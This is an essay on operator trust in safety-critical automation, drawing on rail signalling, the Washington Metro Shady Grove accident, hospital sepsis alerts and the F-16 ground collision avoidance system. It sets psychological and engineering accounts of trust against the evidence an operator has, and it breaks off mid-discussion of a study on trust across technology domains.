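# Trust and confidence in safety-critical automation: what operators need to believe about the systems they rely on

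## Operators, automation and the meaning of trust

Researchers have studied trust in automation since the 1970s. They examine how people come to rely on machines that do part of their work, and when that reliance is justified. They have been concerned with pilots, plant operators and others whose equipment can kill someone when it goes wrong. Over much the same period, computer engineers have worked on the related problem of how to build a system that deserves trust and how to show that it does.

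Signallers on the British railway give trains permission to move and keep them apart. Under normal rules, only one train may occupy a section of track at a time. Until the 1950s, most signallers pulled levers to move the signals and points. In modern signalling centres they work at screens, and Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software in use since the late 1980s, does most of the routine work.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), break that work into steps. With ARS off, the equipment shows each train's identity and location. The signaller then checks the planned route and timing, looks for conflicts with other trains, chooses a route, decides when to set it, and sets it. With ARS on, the software does all of this from the timetable, including working out which train should go first when two need the same junction. The signaller watches and steps in when the software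 seems about to make a poor choice.

ARS is an example of automation. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, defines the term broadly, to cover any technology that selects data, processes it, makes decisions or controls equipment. The signaller is an operator, meaning someone who runs or supervises an automated system, at work or while driving, and has to act if it goes wrong.

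A safety-critical system is one whose failure or unexpected behaviour can kill, injure or cause grave damage. In the signalling centre, the obvious example is the interlocking, which stops a signaller from setting conflicting routes. It was mechanical in the 1800s and now runs on computers. If automatic route setting (ARS) sends trains through a junction in a bad order, they run late, but the interlocking still keeps them apart.

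A case at a level crossing near Witham, in Essex, suggests that lives can depend on ARS. Drivers had complained that signals on the approach to the station cleared late, the trade magazine Rail Engineer reported. To fix this, trains that would stop at Witham were entered as "non-stopping", which kept the crossing closed for longer. Long closures are a safety risk because people who lose patience may cross anyway. Signallers did not know that the setting, which seemed to concern only punctuality, affected the crossing's warning time, and the designer of ARS had not seen the risk either. The designer had also added a rule to delay the crossing's operation, without realising that the interlocking already contained such a delay.

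Signallers have good reason to use automatic route setting (ARS). In a simulator study by Balfe and colleagues, experienced signallers reported less workload with ARS than without it, even during disruption. But in the doctoral thesis *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) found that ARS copes badly when trains run out of order and gives signallers so little feedback that they struggle to understand or predict it. Signallers therefore have to decide, many times in a shift, whether to leave the software alone without knowing exactly what it will do next.

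### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The agent can be a person or a machine. The signaller wants trains to run on time and stay apart, cannot be certain what ARS will do, and is vulnerable to the delay or danger that follows if it does the wrong thing. Lee and See add that trust does not come up where someone does not depend on the agent for anything.

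Other researchers had defined trust differently. Some treated it as an expectation about what another party will do. The most widely accepted definition when Lee and See were writing, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Still others defined trust as the state of being vulnerable after handing over a task. Lee and See object to the last two definitions because workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill also affect what an operator does. A researcher who equates trust with willingness or action will mistake the effects of these factors for the effects of trust.

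In a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a railway signaller comes to believe, from experience, training and conversations with colleagues, that Automatic Route Setting (ARS) handles normal traffic well. That belief, together with what else she knows about the software's purpose and workings, shapes her attitude, a partly emotional judgement that ARS will serve her purposes this afternoon. The attitude inclines her to leave ARS on, but whether she does depends on the circumstances at the workstation. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the task or acting on what it displays.

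### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

An operator can rely on a system she does not trust, because trust is an attitude and other factors also affect whether she acts on it. One grim example comes from the Washington Metro.

On the night of 6 January 1996, the Washington Metro was running all its trains in automatic mode, with computers controlling acceleration, speed and braking. A notice issued the previous November forbade controllers in the operations centre to let drivers switch to manual except in an emergency. Snow began soon after nine, and after ten o'clock drivers started to report that their trains were running past station platforms on slippery track. *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident investigation report, describes what followed almost minute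 by minute.

One of the two controllers on the line said he asked his superintendent several times to allow manual driving and was refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them because those were his instructions. Train T-111 overran one station by all four of its cars and the next by one car. The other controller, who handled the radio, told the driver to continue in automatic. A few minutes later, the driver reported a speed of 75 miles per hour on a stretch where the computer should have held the train to 59. The train ran through Shady Grove, the last station on the line, and hit an empty train standing about 470 feet beyond the platform, killing the driver.

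The controller who kept asking for manual operation plainly did not trust the automatic system on that track, but he relied on it because he had no permission to do anything else. His colleague on the radio felt that the system was "doing what it was supposed to do" when the driver reported that the speed was down to 35, although the train was still travelling at more than 50. He also told investigators that he did not think he had an emergency in which he could step in and "put my job on the line". He seems to have relied on the system partly out of trust and partly out of fear for his job, and it is hard to say how much of each.

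The same split between attitude and behaviour occurs less dramatically in hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, who was sure that a computer alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) was wrong because it ignored her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol anyway, unless a physician approved an override. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, whose senior colleague told him to act on a sepsis alert and give a patient intravenous fluids. Hart saw from the patient's dialysis catheter that her kidneys were failing, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a different treatment. Hart's behaviour matched his attitude, but only because he was willing to defy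 an instruction.

Operators can also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, and others for whom the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. For example, a pilot who gets a late change of runway may trust the autopilot completely but fly by hand because entering the new approach would take longer than flying it. Anyone who judged her trust by how often she used the autopilot would get it wrong. Similarly, someone who looked at the Metro's records for that January night would have found total reliance and might have mistaken it for total trust.

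In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, as the pilots of an Airbus A320 did when they failed to take over from an autopilot that was crashing the aircraft. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley also described the abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this will affect people's performance. The Shady Grove accident fits that description better than it fits misuse. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) attributed the accident to the Metro's management and board, who had made automatic running the standard in all weathers without fully understanding the system's design, and who had not let controllers use their own judgement. In the NTSB's view, the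 controllers had responsibility for the trains without matching authority.

### What engineers mean by dependable

Engineers have their own vocabulary for how machines go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard terms, which came out of an effort that began with a joint committee in 1980. Service is a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether or not users can perceive it, that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never affect the service.

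Train T-111 is an example of a fault leading to an error and then a failure. When a Metro train left a station, the control system sent it a code that capped its speed. If the code did not arrive, the train defaulted to the highest cap, whereas a fail-safe design would have defaulted to the safest state. This design was the fault, and it did no harm as long as trains stopped where they should. At the station before Shady Grove, the front car of T-111 stood beyond the station's track circuit, so the code for 59 miles per hour did not get through and the train's controls held the setting for 75 instead. The wrong setting was the error, and the failure occurred when the train accelerated past 59.

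Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification misdescribed what the system had to do. The Metro's brakes are an example. Tests after the accident found no defect in them, and the unit that kept the wheels from sliding met its specification, which required a slowing rate of 0.88 miles per hour per second on very slippery rail. But the signalling layout was safe only if trains could manage at least 1.65. At the lower rate, a train needs almost twice the distance to stop. A driver who had asked a mechanic to check the brakes would have been told, correctly, that they were in order.

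In the same vocabulary, reliability is the continuity of correct service, while safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. A train that never leaves the depot is very safe but provides no service. Both properties are matters of degree, since faults are unavoidable and, as Avižienis and colleagues put it, no system is ever totally reliable or totally safe.

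Their overall term is dependability, originally "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A second definition gives a test for dependability, which is whether a system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They define trust as "accepted dependence", where dependence is the extent to which one system's dependability depends on another's. This definition of trust doesn't refer to anyone's feelings. By this definition, the Washington Metro trusted its automatic control on the night of the accident because its managers had accepted dependence on it, even though a controller in the operations room was asking to switch it off.

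Psychologists describe trust as a state of mind, while engineers describe it as a dependence that ought to have grounds, and the subject needs both accounts. Measuring how much signallers trust ARS does not show whether ARS deserves that trust. Even when an engineer has established that a system is dependable, its operators may turn it off, or rely on it in weather for which the engineer never had any evidence. Trustworthiness connects the two accounts. It is how far a system deserves trust for a given task, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Researchers use the term calibration for the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do.

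### Four kinds of confidence

"Confidence" has at least four meanings, two concerning how an operator feels and two concerning the evidence about a system. Operators can feel sure of the system, which is close to trust in Lee and See's sense. They can also feel sure of themselves, which may lead them to do a job by hand even when they trust the machine. A statistician who states with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours has used a method that would give a correct limit in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. Engineers say that confidence in a claim is justified when evidence and argument support it, often in a written document called an assurance case.

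For Avižienis and colleagues, justified confidence in a system requires grounds for thinking that its specification is adequate and that the system is likely to meet it. The Metro had good evidence that its anti-slide unit met its specification, because the unit had passed its acceptance tests, but it had no such grounds for believing that a train in automatic mode would stop at Shady Grove in the snow.

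## What an operator has to believe about a system

A signaller who says "I trust ARS" may mean that it rarely breaks down, that it will set sensible routes at the junction she is watching, or that she can step in if it doesn't. She could be right about one of these and wrong about another. Hoffman and colleagues argued in *Trust in Automation* (2013) that a person's trust in a machine consists of many judgements, each about a particular context.

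An operator's trust in a safety-critical system consists of six beliefs. Several published accounts cover parts of this list, but none matches it exactly. Some of the cases below are invented to isolate one false belief, because real accidents usually involve several at once.

### Six beliefs

At the most basic level, an operator has to believe that the system does its job often enough. Route-setting software might shut down twenty times a shift, each time sounding an alarm, leaving the signals at red and handing control to the signaller, exactly as its makers said it would. Nobody would be harmed, but the signaller couldn't rely on the software to route trains. How often is enough depends on the task and the consequences of a failure.

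An operator also has to believe that the system has no harmful side effects. Suppose a ventilator gives a patient the right amount of air at the right rate, but its radio link interferes with the pacemaker of the patient in the next bed. The nurse could easily switch the ventilator off, but she sees no reason to, because it is doing what she wants it to do.

The operator also has to believe that current conditions are ones the designers planned for. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and checked it. Automatic Route Setting, for example, performs poorly when trains run out of order, even though no part of it is broken. The signaller can see this happening and step in, but she would be wrong to rely on the system as she did an hour earlier.

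A system also has to show when it fails. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for at least a day after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The crew could have corrected the course at any point if they had realised it was wrong.

Noticing a failure helps only if the operator can stop the system or take over in time. For example, a car that steers itself on the motorway might sound an alarm the moment it stops detecting the lane markings. If that happens two seconds before a bend, a driver sitting back with her hands in her lap may not be able to take over in time.

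The remaining belief is that the people who built, checked and maintain the system were competent and pass on what they know. Suppose the drug pumps on a ward have worked well for years, but the technician who services them has begun to sign for checks that he skips. The pumps still work tonight, but the nurse who relies on them has been lucky, because she no longer has good grounds for expecting them to work tomorrow. This belief supports the other five, most of which an operator can't check for herself.

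### How the list compares with published accounts

Lee and See divide the information that people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose, as Lee and Moray did in 1992. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and capable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers made it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A signaller might have watched ARS route trains correctly for years (performance), and might know that it works from the timetable (process) and that its designers meant it for timetabled services (purpose).

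When people lack one kind of information about a system, they infer it from another. Someone who has watched the software for long enough forms an idea of how it works, and from that an idea of what it is for. Lee and See report that trust can be fragile when it rests on only one basis and stable when it rests on several. An operator who knows only that a system has a good record may therefore stop trusting it after a single failure. Researchers still divide the bases of trust this way. Wang (2025) applied the division, along with two other models, to more than 200 hours of flight tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot.

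Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, gives a longer list of seven attributes, which first appeared in an early paper on military command systems. Five are attributes of the automation: statistical reliability, usefulness (doing what matters most), robustness (coping with variations of the task), understandability, and explication of intent (telling the user what it will do next). The other two, familiarity and dependence, are attributes of the user.

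| Belief | Performance, process or purpose | Closest of the seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| It does its job often enough | Performance | Statistical reliability, usefulness |
| It does nothing harmful besides | No clear place | None |
| Present conditions are ones its designers planned for | Process and purpose | Robustness |
| It will show when it fails | Process, in part | Understandability and explication of intent, in part |
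| The operator can stop it or take over in time | No clear place | Usefulness, in part |
| Those who built, checked and maintain it were competent and pass on what they know | Purpose, in part | None |

The gaps in the table arise mostly because the published lists have a different purpose. Lee and See study what leads people to trust automation, whereas the six beliefs concern what must be true before it is reasonable to rely on it. Familiarity, for example, may well raise an operator's trust, but it has no counterpart among the six because it doesn't make the machine any safer.

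Sheridan's paper includes harm in a second list of six attributes, which is borrowed from the psychology of morality and meant for more intelligent machines. One of them, care/harm, is the extent to which the automation considers its user's aims and limits and avoids hurting the user. It doesn't cover third parties, such as a patient in the next bed. On taking over from the automation, Sheridan mentions "directability", other researchers' term for a supervisor's ability to control the automation, and treats it as relevant to usefulness.

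Neither list of attributes includes the makers' competence, though Lee and See discuss it as part of the organisational setting in which trust develops. They note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because they know what a particular engineer can do. That is a sensible way to trust a profession, but it gives an operator little information about the person who serviced her equipment last week. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) point out that air traffic controllers have to trust the pilots who are supposed to follow their instructions, as well as their own radar and radios and the safety of their procedures.

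Sheridan holds that the importance of each attribute depends entirely on the context. For the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to shut it down, reliability is critical and the other attributes are essentially irrelevant, because the mechanism has to act instantly and without an operator. For a coffee maker, an ugly design may be enough to make the buyer return it. The reactor example goes a little too far. Nobody can watch a rarely used shutdown mechanism often enough to judge its reliability by experience, so operators depend heavily on whoever tested and maintained it. Operators who have no chance to intervene need better grounds for their other beliefs about the system.

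### Fighter pilots and the ground collision avoidance system

Fighter pilots can fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out from the forces in a hard turn. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US Air Force slides, development began in 1983 or earlier and pilots fiercely resisted it.

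*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the three rules that Auto-GCAS's designers followed, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Doing no harm ranks above avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, because nearly every flight would have ended safely without Auto-GCAS. A harmful intervention on even a tiny fraction of flights could therefore kill more people than the system saves. The rule against impeding the mission makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. They will do so if it takes control during an attack, and then it can't prevent any crashes.

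To find out what pilots would tolerate, the development team had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but this team used time. Their "nuisance budget" runs from the moment a pilot would no longer consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance to the moment the aircraft's hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground.

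Lyons and colleagues surveyed test pilots online and then interviewed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms, and the second was its reliability. Its designers had aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes of this kind that had happened in the past, and the pilots had seen it perform in tests. They also valued two chevrons on the head-up display, which move together as an automatic pull-up approaches. The manoeuvre, which levels the wings and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, was familiar from their own training.

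The belief that mattered most to these pilots was that Auto-GCAS would do nothing unwelcome besides its job, which fits the order of the design rules. The interviews can't show how much more it mattered. These pilots had flown with the system repeatedly. By contrast, in a survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12 per cent reported that the system had ever activated for them. The rest had to rely largely on what other people told them. It therefore matters that a companion study, Niedober (2014), attributes the system's success partly to a strong alignment between the cultures of its engineers and its test pilots.

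The public record of saves also helps. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots (some F-16s carry two people). These figures are good evidence that the system works, but they leave out unwanted pull-ups and any crashes it failed to prevent. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will now begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

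Taking over from Auto-GCAS is different from taking over in a signalling centre. Earlier systems only warned the pilot to pull up, which is useless if she is unconscious. Defence Blog notes that a pilot who is awake can override Auto-GCAS. One who has blacked out can't, but she would have crashed without the system, so she is no worse off if it fails to pull up.

That reasoning holds only as long as pilots don't count on being saved. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto-GCAS will always rescue her may fly more aggressively, and may even use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground she can go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before they had the system. A pilot who flies differently is therefore outside the conditions the designers planned for, even if the aircraft, terrain and weather are the same.

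### Signallers and automatic route setting

Signallers have much more experience of their automation than most pilots have of Auto-GCAS, because they work with it all day. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed signallers at eight workstations in four British signalling centres. The 24 observations covered 21 men, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. Each observation lasted 90 minutes in the late afternoon, and the observer recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Afterwards each man rated his agreement with 19 statements, including one about whether ARS is always available and another that read "I trust ARS".

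On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of their time just monitoring the screens and 9 per cent intervening. They spent another 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as talking to colleagues, reading the paper or making tea. Their responses to the statement "I trust ARS" were neutral overall, and three strongly disagreed. Even so, only one chose not to use the software.

The signallers' other answers help to explain their neutral score for trust in ARS. All of them agreed that it performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well in disruption, and most thought it less competent than they were. The neutral score therefore concealed equally firm views about how ARS performs in the two conditions.

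Balfe and colleagues next compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least, relative to others who had worked at the same workstation. The low interveners were more likely to report that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, less likely to call it unpredictable, and expressed more trust in it overall. The two groups did not differ on competence. Of the six statements about reliability and competence, they differed only on whether they could rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more in real safety-critical systems than reliability and competence, which laboratory studies had found to be the most important influences on trust.

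The evidence for that is suggestive but thin. The comparison of high and low interveners included only 13 signallers. The 19 statements and three kinds of activity (monitoring, intervening and time off task) gave 57 possible comparisons. Nine reached statistical significance, when about three would be expected to do so by chance.

The result is also hard to read as a ranking, because everyone agreed that ARS works well in normal running, and the trains were running more or less normally during most of the observations. A belief that everyone shares can't explain why some people intervene more than others, but it may well be why nearly all of them left the software on. In a laboratory, the experimenter can vary how reliable the automation is, so reliability has a chance to make a difference.

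Understanding also matters, because a signaller who knows how ARS makes its choices can tell whether the traffic in front of her is the sort it handles well, and so when she will need to step in. She can concentrate on that because the interlocking beneath ARS, which other people designed and checked, prevents conflicting routes. A pilot considering Auto-GCAS has no such layer to stop a bad decision from causing a crash, which may be one reason signallers and pilots cared about different things.

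In the questionnaire, the signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, yet Balfe and colleagues state that it doesn't indicate which route it will set. Perhaps these signallers could predict the software so well that they had stopped noticing the lack of information, or perhaps some of them were mistaken. Researchers still need to check whether the beliefs operators report in a questionnaire are true.

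### Reliance by habit and reliance under orders

An experienced signaller might object that nobody thinks like this. She leaves ARS on out of habit, not because she has run through six propositions, and a Metro controller or a nurse may rely on a system because the rules require it. Lee and See's account partly supports this objection. They argue that trust depends on feelings as well as reasoning, and that it guides people most when the automation is too complex to understand completely.

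This is a largely accurate description of what goes on in operators' heads. People can report separate beliefs when asked, for example by rating statements such as "The system state was always clear to me" on the questionnaire in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). But their answers afterwards don't show that they had those thoughts while using the system.

The objection does not affect whether the reliance is safe. A man who walks over the same bridge every morning has no opinion about how much weight it can bear, but it still has to hold him. Similarly, for an operator's reliance to be safe by more than luck, all six beliefs have to be true, even if she never thinks about them.

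*Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a squadron visit by a trainee pilot from an allied country who had blacked out in an F-16 and survived because of Auto-GCAS. This is the extreme case of reliance, because the pilot was unconscious and could not believe anything about the system when it was needed most. Survival still depended on the system working in the conditions of that flight, and on the engineers and test pilots having done their jobs properly.

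Relying on a system out of habit is risky because a belief that was once true can become false without the operator noticing. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American safety group, warned in November 2026 that overreliance on the autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. A pilot who could once have taken over in time may no longer be able to, even though the autopilot hasn't changed, because her belief was partly about her own skill, which has declined.

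When reliance is compulsory, the people who require it become responsible for making sure it is safe. A nurse who has to follow a sepsis alert can't rely on it less when she has doubts, so the hospital needs good grounds for all six beliefs before it makes the rule. It also needs to hear from her when one of them turns out to be false.

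## How this differs from trust in an ordinary product

A person needs very few of the six beliefs to trust a music app. If the app plays the wrong song, she skips it. Her trust comes from using the app and liking how it works, which is usually good enough. Operators form the same kind of trust because they use their equipment every day and come to like or dislike it. But on a hospital ward or in a cockpit, this trust is a poor guide to whether the equipment is safe.

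### Usability trust in the software standards

The idea of usability trust comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international software quality standard. Its 2011 edition defined trust as a person's "confidence that a product or system will behave as intended" and listed it as one part of satisfaction, along with usefulness, pleasure and comfort. Satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency together made up usability.

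Danger came under a heading separate from usability, called freedom from risk, which meant how far a product reduces potential risks to money, life, health or the environment. A product could therefore get top marks for usability, including trust, and still be dangerous. This division is sensible for a word processor, but for a drug pump it separates the nurse's confidence from the pump's safety, which is what she most needs to be confident about.

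The 2011 edition also listed eight characteristics of the product itself, such as reliability and security, but not safety. In 2023 the two organisations split the standard into volumes. The product-quality volume of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) keeps the number 25010 and adds safety as a ninth characteristic. Safety has five parts: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Some of these resemble the beliefs an operator needs. Hazard warning, for example, bears on whether a system shows that something is wrong. The Washington Metro's train control would have scored badly on fail safe because it defaulted to the highest speed cap when no code arrived.

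Trust moved to another volume, ISO/IEC 25019, which covers the quality of a product in use. It now comes under "acceptability" and is called "trustworthiness", which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary on a website about software quality, defines as the extent to which people "have confidence that their expectations are met in a verifiable way". The new name is confusing, because the definition still concerns what people feel, whereas trustworthiness normally means how far a system deserves their trust. But "in a verifiable way" is a real improvement, because it requires that somebody be able to check whether the expectations are met. Under the 2011 wording, a nurse who felt sure of a pump because it had a nice screen counted as trusting it as fully as one who had seen its test results.

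ISO/IEC also made a change that is less helpful to operators by removing context coverage from the 2023 model. In the 2011 edition, this characteristic included how well a product works in all the contexts its makers specified and in others beyond them, which is close to the operator's belief that the designers planned for current conditions. In the 2023 model, the context of use is instead something to specify in advance, and to specify again if it changes. That is logical, but someone first has to notice the change, and on a night shift that person is probably the operator.

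### Ease of use and trust

People tend to trust products that are pleasant to use. *The impact of interface usability on trust in Web retailers* (Roy, Dewit and Aubert, 2001) found a strong relationship between interface quality and trust among 66 people who shopped for books on websites whose interfaces varied in quality. *Relationship between trust and usability in virtual environments* (Salanitri, Hare and colleagues, 2015) studied three virtual reality systems, one of them a flight simulator, and found a strong relationship between satisfaction and trust.

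A NASA study comes closer to safety-critical work. Flight controllers on the ground plan the schedule that astronauts follow. On a distant mission, radio delays would leave the crew waiting for an answer whenever the plan had to change, so NASA is developing Playbook, software that would let astronauts plan their own day. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski trained 31 people to use it. The user drags activities onto a timeline, and Playbook marks in red any that break a constraint. Each participant completed nine trials, either building a schedule from 24 activities or rearranging an existing one, then filled in one questionnaire about trust and another about the experience of using the software.

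The Playbook software was equally reliable and predictable for everyone throughout the experiment, but participants who liked it more also trusted it more. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, trust correlated at 0.69 with how attractive they found Playbook, 0.67 with how dependable it seemed, 0.64 with its efficiency and 0.51 with its novelty. The lowest correlation was 0.41, with how easy the software was to understand. Trust did not correlate significantly with participants' general disposition to trust, their workload or their scheduling experience.

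With so few participants, these figures are rough. The true correlation with attractiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.84, so the order of the qualities means little. The study also can't show that usability causes trust. Participants filled in both questionnaires at the end of the same session, and those who had enjoyed it may have given high marks for everything. Research on how a product's looks affect its perceived usability has a similar weakness. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* notes that many studies had found a correlation, but few experiments had varied looks and usability separately.

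In 2012, Acemyan and Kortum studied how usability relates to trust in consumer products and voting systems. According to Marquez and colleagues, this work suggests that advertising and brand reputation can obscure the relationship, because users then judge by more than their own experience. *Usability and Trust in E-Banking*, a survey of 185 Italian students with jobs, fits this. Among those who already banked online, trust in the bank and its security mattered more than the website's usability. Marquez and colleagues argue that astronauts will have no brand or advertising to go by, only their experience of the system. They recommend that designers of future scheduling tools prioritize usability because it promotes and maintains trust.

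This result is a warning for safety. Playbook was equally reliable for everyone, so something other than differences in reliability must explain why some participants trusted it more than others. Those who trusted it more also tended to find it more attractive.

Suppose a hospital has two models of drug pump. One has a bright, clear screen and gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 hours. The other has a clumsy screen and gives a wrong dose once in 10 million hours. If nurses' trust works the way trust seems to have worked in the Playbook study, they may well prefer the first pump until it harms someone. Improving its screen further would raise their trust without making its dosing more reliable.

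Marquez and colleagues suggest that user-friendly features might help calibrate trust. These features could help where people trust a good system too little, but a feature that raises trust in good and bad systems alike will worsen overtrust in the bad ones.

Many operators are in much the same position as the Playbook participants. Their equipment almost never fails in front of them, so they have little to judge it by except how it looks and handles. However, the Playbook study doesn't show that attractiveness would outweigh reliability if both varied.

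### What changes when a failure can kill

Someone judging an ordinary product can weigh its benefits against its faults. If a music app picks a bad song one time in ten, and skipping it takes five seconds, a listener will lose about eight minutes over a thousand songs and may well think the app is worth it. A hospital can't judge an infusion pump this way. If one infusion in 100,000 kills the patient, and the hospital gives 100,000 infusions a year, about one patient a year will die, even though almost every nurse will be satisfied with the pump every day.

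Users can also undo most failures of ordinary products. The 2011 standard defines recoverability as how well a product can recover the affected data and return to the desired state after a failure. That helps a writer whose word processor crashes, but it can't help a patient who has died of an overdose. A shopper can try a product for a week and return it if it disappoints her, whereas an operator who relies on trial and error may discover that a system is unsafe only through a fatal accident.

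The user of an ordinary product usually suffers most of the harm when it fails, but the failure of a safety-critical system often harms someone other than its operator. At Shady Grove, the driver was at risk on the train while the controllers were in an operations centre. *Trust in technology-mediated collaborative health encounters* examines patients as passive users of technology, who depend on a device without operating it. A survey of nurses' satisfaction with a pump therefore leaves out the patients it could kill. Pilots and drivers share the danger, which gives them a strong reason to care whether their equipment is safe but no extra information about whether it is.

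A consumer who distrusts a product can usually stop using it, and if enough people do so, the maker will notice. *The Trust in Voting Systems (TVS) Measure* (Acemyan, Kortum and Oswald, 2022) describes American voters who must either use the system at their polling station on election day or not vote. Many operators have as little choice. People who keep using a music app for years are probably fairly happy with it, but nurses may follow a compulsory sepsis alert for years only because they want to keep their jobs.

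### What a career can teach about rare failures

The user of an ordinary product can often learn from experience how frequently it fails. A student whose music app picks 20 songs a day and gets one in ten wrong will hear about 14 bad choices a week, and will soon have a fair idea of the rate.

An operator who works with a system for 1,500 hours a year over 30 years gets 45,000 hours of experience with it. Multiplying those hours by the hourly failure rate gives the number of failures she can expect to see. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus that number.

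| Failure rate | Failures expected in 45,000 hours | Chance of seeing none | Failures expected across 10,000 such careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours | 4.5 | 1% | 45,000 |
| One per million hours | 0.045 | 95.6% | 450 |
| One per 10 million hours | 0.0045 | 99.6% | 45 |

Over a 30-year career, an operator will almost certainly see a failure of the system that fails once in 10,000 hours. The other two systems will look the same to nearly everyone who works with them, although one is ten times safer. A career without a failure hardly helps to tell them apart, because it is only about 4 per cent more likely with the safer system. An operator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after such a career, be about 51 per cent sure that she had used the safer one.

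Across 10,000 careers, the difference still amounts to about 405 failures, each of which could kill someone. No single operator could detect it, but an organisation that collected records from all of them could. Statisticians can calculate how many hours of failure-free running would support a claim of one failure per million hours, and the total is far longer than one career.

These figures are a best case, in which the operator notices every failure and nobody changes the system for 30 years. She learns nothing from a silent failure. A software update can also introduce new faults, so she may learn little about the new version from her experience of the old one.

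Operators learn from small glitches and near misses as well as outright failures. Their opinions of a product also have some basis in fact. Kortum and Peres (2014) compared people's ratings on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, with how often they succeeded at their tasks, and found a reasonably strong positive correlation in both laboratory and field studies. Usability ratings therefore contain information about things that happen often, such as whether a nurse manages to set a pump.

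Even for frequent events, though, one measure of usability may be a poor guide to another. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) used the raw data from 73 studies and found that correlations between the measures were generally low. For example, users may still make many errors with a system that is quick to use.

### Whether people trust less when the stakes are high

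Usability trust would be less of a worry if people became more cautious when lives were at stake. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) tested how trust varies between kinds of technology. The 146 participants were students, US military cadets and older adults with an average age of about 70. Each read 16 short stories about automation in consumer electronics, banking, transport or health, in which the technology either worked or failed. After each story, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the story's character should trust the technology. The researchers classed transport and health as the domains where a failure could injure or kill.

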